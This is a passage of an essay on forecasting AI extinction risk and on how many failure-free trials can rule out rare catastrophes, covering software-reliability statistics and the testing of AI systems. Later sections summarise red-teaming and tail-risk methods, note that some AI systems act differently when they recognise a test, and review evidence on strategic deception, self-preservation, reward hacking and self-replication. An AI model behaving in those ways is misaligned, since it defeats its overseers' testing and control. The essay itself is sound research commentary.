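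Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower than that. How many questions must they answer for F to have a 95 percent chance of the better average score?

There are two common ways to score probability forecasts. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

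G has a floor of ε = 0.01, so F and G differ only on the fraction ε of questions whose true probability is below ε. On those questions, F's average advantage is about ε/4 by the log score and ε²/3 by the Brier score. Averaged over all questions, the advantage is about ε²/4 (0.000025) by the log score and ε³/3 (0.0000003) by the Brier score.

Chance variation easily hides advantages this small. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so an average over *N* questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1/*N*). F's advantage is detectable only if that standard deviation is much smaller than the advantage. This requires *N* to be on the order of 1/ε⁴, a hundred million, for the log score and 1/ε⁶, a trillion, for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if a forecaster systematically overestimates rare risks, this is "simply empirically undetectable".

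However, the figure of a hundred million questions assumes that F and G answer different questions. F might get the elections with surprising results while G gets the predictable ones, and most of the questions are needed to average out this luck. If F and G answered the same questions, as forecasters can in a tournament, they would give the same forecast on 99 percent of them and receive the same score whatever happened, so luck on those questions would cancel exactly.

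The quantity to study is then *D*, the difference between their scores on the same question. The number of questions needed, *N*, is roughly 1.645² × Var(*D*)/E(*D*)², where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 95 percent. For the log score, the mean and variance of *D* are both about ε²/4, so *N* is about 2.7 ÷ 0.000025, or 108,000. For the Brier score, *N* is about 81,000. If the organisers ask only about events with a true probability below 1 percent, they can drop the 99 percent of questions that provide no information and need only about a thousand.

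| Set-up | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 10⁸ | 10¹² |
| Different questions, with the constants worked out | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹² |
| Same questions | about 10⁵ | about 10⁵ |
| Same questions, all with a true probability below 1% | about 10³ | about 10³ |

So a habit of overestimating rare risks is detectable in principle, but a thousand questions is still a lot in practice. They would have to be about largely unrelated events, and somebody would have to wait for the answers. The tournament had 172 questions on all subjects, and only 38 of them had answers three years later. Even a forecaster who passed such a test would have shown skill with, say, rare floods and coups, and it would still be doubtful whether that skill carries over to AI. This doubt supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case more strongly than the arithmetic does.

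They also argue that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so it seems wise to err on the high side. They explain more exactly in a footnote that the rule rewards people for stating the mean of the values they consider possible. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2 percent or one in a million should say 1 percent. That is much closer to the higher value, but it is also the right number for calculating expected losses, so it is odd to call this a bias.

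### Replies to the critique

Hickman (2024) answered the essay a month later in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman worked at Metaculus, a forecasting website, and had earlier worked at the institute that ran the tournament. Hickman argues that everyone in the debate makes forecasts anyway. A person who calls a risk "not urgent" has estimated it, but in words that mean different things to different readers.

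Numbers also let people say what would change their minds. In Hickman's example, you put the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and I put it at 10 percent. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. You had given this a 1 percent chance, and you now raise your estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. I had given it an 80 percent chance, so I raise mine only to 10.2 percent.

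The figures in this example cannot all be right. Someone who sees a 1 percent chance of an attack, and who would put the probability of extinction at one in a thousand if the attack happened, should already put it at no less than one in 100,000, which is ten times the figure given. The error helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if both events had merely been called very unlikely.

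Hickman's best evidence is about war. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast was 34 percent on 15 December, 45 percent on 28 January and 70 percent on 11 February, while respected outlets were still publishing claims that Russia would not or probably would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, where satellites can detect troops gathering and the outcome is known within months. Narayanan and Kapoor do not dispute that forecasting works in geopolitics. Extinction by AI, however, offers neither such visible signs nor an answer within months.

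A reader who commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay found a more serious problem. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can estimate the risk, but they also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make extinction more likely. If the estimates are too unreliable to show that the risk is large, they are also too unreliable to show that it is small enough to make restrictions unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend the claim in a later essay, and in a footnote they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, whereas MIRI placed it on the developer. Assigning the burden of proof determines who has to justify their position, but it doesn't help estimate the danger.

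The experiment-first argument has the same weakness, because the value of an early safety measure depends on the size of the risk. A stronger case for premise 2 makes premise 4 harder to defend as a general rule.

Ignorance does not make a risk large either. titotal imagines a man named Ed who knows nothing about volcanoes. Ed therefore gives a 5 percent chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within 50 years, and thinks it would be arrogant to go lower. Geologists' best estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's is about 700 times too high.

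Another reader of the essay asked what these probabilities assume about human behaviour. An asteroid approaches without human involvement, so astronomers can state the risk before anyone tries to deflect it. AI exists only because people build it, and the companies that make it more capable also try to make it controllable because customers want that. A forecast of 3 percent therefore already includes a guess about future safety work. If a government does less about safety because of the forecast, the forecast may turn out to be too low.

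### How the short-term forecasts turned out

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can usefully forecast AI milestones if the questions are clear. The tournament tested this, and its participants did badly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions resolved so far. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI achieved.

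| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters in that earlier contest also underestimated progress on benchmarks, though they overestimated growth in computing power and research publications.

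Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on the Forecasting Research Institute's newer series of surveys, gave a 60 percent chance that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, as Live Science reported. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, which measures this, reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Superforecasters have learned from such surprises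 and now expect AI to master eight-hour tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the experts do.

The short-term results do not establish that the experts are also right about extinction. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts had been even more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about green technology. Participants who did better on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest. The four AI results in the table are also far from independent, because all four stem from one wave of better language models.

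The tournament's closing survey gives a rough idea of how much the superforecasters' error about speed could matter. Among the participants who answered it, superforecasters had put the probability of extinction by AI by 2100 at 0.225 percent, and experts had put it at 2 percent. When Hadshar's co-organisers asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the figures rose to 1 percent and 6 percent. So a superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070, and changed nothing else, should multiply the old estimate by four or five, and the result would still be far below the experts' estimate. Most of the disagreement is about what happens after AGI arrives, which no benchmark has tested.

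Some evidence could change the two sides' views before then. The sceptics in the 2023 study had little patience for long theoretical arguments, but said they would change their minds if real systems showed dangerous abilities. One of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Yet they expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two sides.

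### Deciding with a range

A policymaker who distrusts every estimate of a disaster's probability can still calculate the probability above which a safety measure is worth its cost. Suppose that a disaster would cost $10 trillion, and that estimates of its probability run from 0.1 percent to 10 percent. An auditing rule that costs $100 million and reduces the probability by a tenth is worth adopting if the probability is above 0.01 percent. Even the lowest estimate is higher than that, so everyone in the range should favour the rule. A pause that costs $100 billion and halves the probability is worth adopting only if the probability is above 2 percent. Some estimates are below that threshold and others above it, so the decision depends on which estimate is used.

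These figures are invented, and in practice people also have to guess how much a rule would reduce the danger. The method works less well when the possible loss is so large that even a tiny probability seems to justify anything. Still, it shows which decisions depend on the disputed number, so people don't have to argue about the others.

A government that still wants a single number should find out how it was calculated. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculated a best estimate of 1.6 percent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but thought a whole distribution was more honest because "means are misleading" when the inputs differ by orders of magnitude. In the discussion of the paper, critics objected to the use of a geometric mean. If one adviser says 10 percent and another says 0.001 percent, the ordinary average is about 5 percent, but the geometric mean is 0.1 percent. A government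 that thinks the two advisers are equally likely to be right needs the ordinary average to calculate the expected number of deaths.

Governments can also prepare measures that take effect only under certain conditions. The experts' estimate of catastrophe in 2026 was five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, and people will be able to see by 2030 which is happening. Forecasters disagree much less about smaller disasters. In the same survey, experts gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and superforecasters gave 70 percent. A government could use those figures to plan for failures of power grids or hospitals without taking a side on the risk of extinction.

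Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader who asked how they could know that restrictions were unnecessary accepted this advice but wanted the policies to also be good enough if the risk turns out to be high.

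## How many failure-free trials it takes to rule out a rare catastrophe

Forecasters disagree widely about rare disasters, which is a reason to follow the sceptic's advice and run tests instead. The first half of premise 3 is that experiments can supply the missing knowledge. This is most plausible when people test the same machine they will use, under the same conditions, and when a failure during the test does no lasting harm. Even then, they may need more trials than anyone can run.

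### The rule of three

Suppose that a machine has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial, and that the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A large *p* makes a long clean run very unlikely, so a tester who sees one can reject large values of *p*. By convention, testers reject any value that would give the clean run a probability below 5 percent. The borderline value satisfies

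(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who tries 300 parachutes and sees them all open can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 will fail. If the failure rate were higher, 300 successes in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time.

For 99 percent confidence, the number of failure-free trials needed is about 4.6 divided by the failure rate to be ruled out. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calculates that a tester needs about 4,600 trials to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and 46,000 to show less than once in 10,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. A shutdown system has to act only in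 an emergency, so testers can feed it one simulated emergency after another.

The usual target for an airliner control system, which has to work all the time, is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even a system that just meets this target would have about a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and every airliner has many such systems.

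### What the tester believed beforehand

The rule of three doesn't account for what a tester knew before the test. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a prior (how plausible each failure rate seemed before the test) and updates it on the result.

Let λ be the number of failures per hour. The probability of *t* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*t*). Littlewood and Strigini first use a flat prior, which treats all values of λ as equally plausible. After *t* failure-free hours, the probability density of λ is then *t*e^(−λ*t*). To find the probability of surviving another *s* hours, we average e^(−λ*s*) over this distribution:

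∫ e^(−λ*s*) *t*e^(−λ*t*) dλ = *t*/(*t* + *s*), with λ running from zero to infinity.

If *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half. A machine that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running for another million. The same distribution gives a 95 percent probability that λ is below 3/*t*, so on this prior the Bayesian result matches the rule of three.

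Littlewood and Strigini admit that a flat prior is unrealistic, because engineers usually have some reason to trust their own work. They therefore asked how much trust an engineer would need before testing. In their example, the engineer can test a program for only 1,000 hours and wants to end up 50 percent confident that it will run for a million hours without failing. Under one prior that gives this result, the engineer is already 46 percent confident before the test, so the test adds four percentage points.

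A failure-free test raises confidence more under some priors than others. Suppose an engineer gives a program a 1 percent chance of being perfect and otherwise expects it to fail about once in 100 hours. A program that bad would survive 1,000 hours only about once in 22,000 attempts, so after a clean test the engineer should be more than 99 percent sure that the program is perfect. But suppose the engineer had also given a 1 percent chance to the program failing once in 100,000 hours. Such a program would pass the test 99 times out of 100, so the engineer would be left with roughly even odds between a perfect program and one that fails about once in 11 years. The engineer can be confident after the test only if they had already ruled out such a rare fault, which is the kind people worry about when the concern is a rare catastrophe.

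Because so much depends on the prior, some researchers use conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, then calculates with the least favourable prior that fits them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives the lowest probability of future failure-free operation that an assessor can claim with this method. The method protects against wishful thinking, but it cannot make up for too little testing.

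### Copies, repairs and backup programs

Testers can shorten the 340,000 years of testing by running many machines at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how much time this saves for a target of one failure per billion 10-hour flights. The table shows how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure in a system that just meets the target.

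| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford to run more than ten copies of a system at once. Computers have since become much cheaper, and testers can now simulate enormous numbers of operating hours. In a 20-year retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) welcomed this but noted that the simulator and the program that checks the answers then become sources of doubt. Parallel testing also requires that a failure in one copy stays inside the test, because running 10,000 copies of something that could cause a global catastrophe would cause it 10,000 times sooner.

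Another approach is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. This works for modest reliability targets, but the returns diminish quickly. In one military-style command and control program that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the expected time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing. After nearly twelve times as much testing (74,364 seconds), it was 1,054 seconds, less than four times as long. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures and take longer to find. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for one experimental program to the aviation target and found that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, the last of which would take 340,000 years to find.

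Engineers protect aircraft against hardware failures by installing backup parts, and a similar approach might protect against software errors. Separate teams write three programs to the same specification, and the system follows the majority. Suppose each program gives a wrong answer with probability *p* = 1 in a million. If the programs fail independently, the probability that at least two are wrong at once is about 3*p*², or 3 in a trillion. At one calculation per second, the system would fail about once every 100 million hours. Testers can measure a rate of one in a million, so this method appears to let them demonstrate a failure rate too low to measure directly.

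The calculation depends on the versions of a program failing independently. Butler and Finelli show that without this assumption, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 percent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Littlewood, this happens because programmers tend to make similar mistakes and because some inputs are hard for every program.

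Testers could try to measure how often the versions fail together, but joint failures may also be too rare to measure. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but the true figure might be once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably produce no joint failure in either case, so the testers could not tell that the estimate based on independence was a thousand times too low. Extra versions make a system safer, but testing cannot show that they make it safe enough to meet the aviation target.

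### Assumptions behind the rule

Even the modest bounds testers can reach depend on four assumptions: the trials match real use, the trials are independent, the machine stays the same, and somebody notices any failures.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a simple example of trials that do not match real use. An image classifier recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. Its measured accuracy will be 94 percent if nine-tenths of the test pictures are cats, but 86 percent if nine-tenths are dogs. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, its accuracy is 90.7 percent. Mismatches can also cause accidents. In 1996, engineers reused guidance software from the Ariane 4 rocket, where it had worked well, in the new Ariane 5. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster than the software could handle, and it broke up within a minute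 of launch. Some AI systems also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes it even harder to match trials to real use.

Trials that are not independent provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If a tester asks every question in ten slightly different wordings and all ten always turn out alike, 3,000 clean trials provide only as much evidence as 300, and the true upper bound on the failure rate is ten times higher. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when assessors suspect their tests are linked, those who start with too little confidence can end up with even less after a long clean run. In some cases, a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures, possibly because a perfect record may be a sign that all the tests were nearly the same.

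After any change to the machine, the old trials may no longer count. A repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, so Littlewood thinks the cautious course is to treat a repaired program as a new one and count only the time since the last repair. Under this rule, a developer who updates a system every few weeks would never accumulate much failure-free time. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes newer methods that carry over some evidence from before an update to a self-driving car, but they require a reason to believe that the update was an improvement.

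If a checker catches a fraction *d* of the failures, a clean record over *n* trials shows only that *dp* is below 3/*n*, so the bound on the failure rate *p* rises to 3/(*dn*). A checker that misses half the failures doubles the bound. If a checker can never recognise a certain kind of failure, no number of trials can bound the rate of that kind.

### Searching for rare failures

Most random trials test easy cases, so testers can often learn more by trying to provoke a failure, which AI developers call red-teaming. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the two approaches. Suppose testers want to know whether a model responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. If it passes a benchmark of 520 prompts without a harmful response, they should multiply the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which hardly changes them. If the choice is between 1 in 100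 and 1 in 200, the same result cuts the odds of the higher rate to about a fourteenth of what they were. Passing the benchmark is therefore much stronger evidence about common harms than about rare ones.

Suppose a skilled red team would break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent of the time. If it fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Testers would need about 4,400 random prompts to learn as much in the 1-in-1,000 case. Kaur chose these percentages only as an illustration, and the real ones are hard to measure. Finding out how often a red team breaks unsafe models requires unsafe models to test it on, and there are none for a kind of failure that no AI has ever shown.

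Provoking failures does not by itself show how often they would happen unprovoked. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, correct for this with importance sampling. They alter a language model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then reduce the weight of each harmful answer accordingly. An answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Random sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many samples for the same accuracy.

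Their results also show that a few failure-free trials are weak evidence of safety. They put 313 harmful requests to the model Llama-3.1-8B. With one answer per request, 1.6 percent of the requests produced a harmful answer, but with 10,000 answers per request, 74 percent produced at least one. Paraphrasing one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes also raised the probability of a harmful answer from another model, Phi-4, from about one in a million to 19 percent.

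The method needs access to a model's internal workings. It also relies on another AI to judge which answers are harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. It works only for failures that the altered model produces reasonably often, and a tester has to know roughly what kind of failure to look for.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Engineers who need to prepare for a thousand-year flood may have only a century of records, so they extrapolate from the largest floods they have. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply the same idea to AI. Even a prompt that a model nearly always refuses has some small probability *p* of producing a harmful answer. They estimate *p* for each test prompt, convert it into a score ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten highest scores. If *S* is the fraction of prompts that score above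 ψ, then at the top end

ln *S* ≈ *a*ψ + *b*,

where *a* and *b* are constants that they estimate from those ten scores. By extending this line, they can predict the score that only one prompt in 100,000 will exceed, even if they have tested only 1,000 prompts.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of settings, 72 percent were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. This is impressive accuracy for outcomes the testers had not observed. But the longest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, while the gap between what software tests usually show and the aviation target is four or five. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so they did not study what happens when users start asking new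 kinds of questions.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found cases where the method fails. When they used it to predict how likely a model was to begin its response to real users' toxic prompts with an offensive word, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. One possible cause is a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts will probably include none of these, but ten billion prompts from users will include about a hundred. No forecaster can predict these rare prompts if the other prompts carry no information about them.

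Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecasting method, training it so that its worst failures would lie close to the line that the forecast extends. This reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two small experiments, one with a language model that had to keep a password secret and one with an agent that had to avoid traps. Developers might similarly make other systems easier to test. However, all these forecasts rely on near misses, so they have nothing to extrapolate from if a catastrophe gives no sign of getting closer before it happens.

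### Knowledge of the design

So far the tester has treated the machine as a closed box, but engineers also know how they built it. Even a good building method is weaker evidence than people might expect. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 92 percent, which leaves an 8 percent chance that the next product misses its target. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification can be much stronger evidence, but the proof may contain an error and the specification may leave something out.

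Littlewood describes a more promising way to combine tests with knowledge of the design. The Sizewell B reactor has a complex shutdown system with 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired backup. Suppose tests show that such a complex system fails in at most 1 emergency in 10,000, and engineers who have analysed the backup are 99 percent sure that it has no faults. Even if a faulty backup would always fail whenever the main system does, the probability that both fail is at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or one in a million. This calculation assumes that the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup has a fault, which is easier to believe than that two complex programs fail independently. It also requires a backup simple enough for people to analyse completely. A reactor's backup only has to shut the reactor down, but it is much harder to say what an equally simple backup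 for a highly capable AI would be.

### Bishop's argument about fleets

Bishop (2013) argues in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that a fleet of aircraft can be safe enough even if nobody can show that its software is extremely reliable. Once engineers find a software fault, they can repair it in every aircraft, so the software's failure rate can fall over the life of the fleet.

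Suppose that after each failure, engineers have a probability *p*_fix of finding and repairing the fault, and that the airlines ground the fleet while they try. The fault will then cause 1/*p*_fix failures on average before it is gone. If the software has *N* dangerous faults, and each failure leads to an accident with probability *p*_acc, the expected number of accidents over the life of the fleet is at most

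*N* × *p*_acc/*p*_fix.

The failure rate does not appear in this formula. A fault that causes failures more often also gets its repair sooner.

In Bishop's example, the software has one dangerous fault, engineers have a 10 percent chance of repairing it after each failure, and pilots and backup systems prevent an accident in 999 out of 1,000 failures. Over the fleet's lifetime, the expected number of failures is ten and the expected number of accidents is 0.01. If the aircraft keep flying during repairs, and each repair takes three months, the expected number of accidents rises to 0.021. For a fleet that grows steadily for five years, this is about 1.3 accidents per billion hours, close to the aviation target. With the same tests and pilots but no repairs, Bishop could have claimed a rate no better than 100 accidents per billion hours.

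These figures are Bishop's estimates, and the assumption of a single dangerous fault is hard to check. Delays in fixing a fault can also be deadly. A design fault in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software contributed to a crash in October 2018. The fleet kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second aircraft crashed the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Bishop acknowledges that the first passengers may face a higher risk than later ones, and that regulators did not accept arguments of this kind in 2013. One way to limit the early risk is to start with a small fleet and expand it as failure-free hours accumulate. Researchers on self-driving cars call this confidence bootstrapping.

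Bishop's argument depends on nearly all failures being harmless and on engineers learning from them. It may suit an AI that writes faulty code or gives bad advice, because developers can usually correct those failures. But if the first failure is a global catastrophe, *p*_acc is 1 and nobody can make repairs afterwards. The argument is therefore no reason for confidence in an AI that people could not regain control of after its first serious failure.

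### How regulators certify aircraft anyway

Bishop reports a common view that realistic software tests cannot demonstrate failure rates below about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 hours. If each critical aircraft system failed once every 10,000 hours, with 100 such systems per aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year worldwide, there could be 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number was around 40 a year from all causes, so engineers had achieved far lower failure rates than they could have demonstrated by testing.

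Regulators allowed these aircraft to fly without numerical proof that the software met the target. DO-178B, the aviation industry's software guidance from 1992, sets no numerical limits on software errors because the available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the necessary level. Instead, it recommends careful procedures for developing, checking and documenting the software. Littlewood and Strigini objected that such procedures provide far less assurance than the target requires. Littlewood later agreed that good practice is necessary but found no evidence that it is sufficient.

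Experience with similar designs makes the system defensible. A new airliner usually differs only in limited ways from predecessors that have flown for millions of hours. Engineers can improve the parts that caused trouble and leave the rest alone. Littlewood and Strigini accept this reasoning where the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways, but warn that strengthening one part can shift the strain to another. The 737 MAX revised a design from the 1960s, so even a long record can mislead people about a new feature.

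Aviation partly supports premise 3 of the experiment-first argument, because decades of flying can be seen as an enormous experiment. But somebody had to decide that each new type of aircraft was safe enough to carry passengers before it had a record of its own.

The first example of a new technology has no such predecessors. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that when nobody can verify a system's safety in advance, people can use it with limited confidence, decide not to use it, or openly accept a weaker safety requirement for its first years. They considered accepting a weaker requirement a political decision about acceptable risk, and did not want engineers to hide that decision by claiming more than their evidence could prove.

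## What experiments on today's AI show about later AI

Older airliners give people some reason to trust a new one. Today's AI is the nearest thing to an older version of an AI that nobody could stop, and researchers can experiment on it. If premise 3 of the experiment-first argument is right, those experiments are the only way to learn about the later system before somebody builds it. But the later system will be a different machine, so somebody has to argue that the results carry over to it. A million failure-free trials would, by the rule of three, put a model's failure rate below about 3 in a million, but without such an argument they would put no limit on its successor's failure rate.

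### What can be wrong with a test

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) judge experiments on AI using three terms that AI researchers have borrowed from psychologists, who have long argued about whether intelligence tests measure intelligence.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. In 2025, Needham and colleagues studied whether language models can distinguish tests from real use. Public test questions may have been in a model's training data, in which case the model could recognise them from memory without understanding its situation.

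Content validity is the degree to which a test covers everything it is meant to measure. For example, to spread beyond its developer's reach, an AI would have to copy itself, find computers to run on and go unnoticed, all without human help. Models have done parts of this in experiments, but a model that can do each part separately may still fail to do them all together.

External validity is how well a result holds outside the experiment. Salvi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which people debated either a language model or another person. The participants were similar to one another and the debates followed fixed rules, so the result may not hold for people who argue with a chatbot at home.

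Experiments on today's AI can teach us about later AI only if their external validity extends further, from one system to another. A language model deceives people by writing something misleading. Uuk and colleagues suggest that a future system built on other principles might deceive people by withholding data or tampering with its surroundings, and testers who only read its text could miss that.

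### Nineteen studies of loss of control

Uuk and colleagues say that developers have lost control of an AI when they can no longer reliably predict or steer its behaviour. They used published accounts of how this might happen to list eight properties that would make a system hard to control. They then collected 19 studies that tested models for at least one of these properties. Some studies tested for several, so there were 25 pairs of study and property to assess.

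Three of the authors independently graded each pair for construct, content and external validity. The possible grades were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority grade counted. A fixed rule then turned the three grades into a label:

- If any grade is "insufficient", the evidence is speculative.
- If no grade is "insufficient" and at least two are "reasonable", the property is highly plausible, or highly implausible if the study found evidence against it.
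- Otherwise, the property is weakly plausible or weakly implausible.

The authors gave each property the label that its best evidence supported, as long as most of the evidence agreed. They called a property speculative if the evidence for and against it was weak and about evenly balanced. They also worked out which labels a stricter rater and a more generous one would have given.

| Property | Studies for / against | Verdict | Stricter rater | More generous rater |
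|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (plans and acts on its own) | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (makes and maintains copies of itself) | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learns a wrong goal that happened to work in training) | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion (changes people's minds) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
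| Reward hacking (earns rewards in ways its developers did not intend) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resists being shut down) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knows what it is and where it is) | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception (creates false beliefs to get something) | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

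The overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This verdict summarizes the table and was not calculated from it, because nobody has a tested model of how the eight properties combine.

The label "weakly plausible" grades the evidence for a danger and does not mean that the danger is unlikely. An almost certain danger would get the same label as a remote one if researchers had studied both only in artificial settings. A government therefore cannot use the label to decide whether the risk is high enough to justify an audit or a pause.

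The label is also less informative than the careful procedure suggests. About 79 percent of the grades were "proceed with caution", and three such grades automatically produce a "weakly" label. Twenty of the 25 pairs received that label. For most properties, then, the label shows which way the studies pointed and that all of them had noticeable flaws. The raters were unanimous on 60 percent of the grades, and nearly all their disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

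All three raters list the Future of Life Institute among their affiliations. This verdict is restrained, even though the institute called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The other authors include researchers at the University of Cambridge and RAND. The authors report no specific funding for the work.

The choice of studies is a bigger worry. The paper favours studies that influenced debates about AI safety, and it acknowledges that these probably over-represent striking results, since experiments that find nothing get little attention. It argues that this bias makes its conclusion safer, because even studies skewed towards alarming results supported only weak verdicts. That is a good reason to doubt that the paper understates the evidence, but it could still overstate it. The verdicts on several properties rest on one or two positive studies, and a couple of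 overlooked negative ones could have changed "weakly plausible" to "speculative".

The collection is also old. The search ended in August 2025, so every system in the collection dates from mid-2025 or earlier. The paper describes those systems as one generation behind the frontier, and developers have released several stronger models since.

None of the 25 pairs earned a "reasonable" grade for external validity. Better experiments could improve some of the grades, but Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible researcher could earn a high one for the most dangerous properties. The most realistic way to test whether an AI would escape its developer, for example, is to give it a real chance to escape. A government that insists on evidence of that quality before acting will have to wait until an accident happens.

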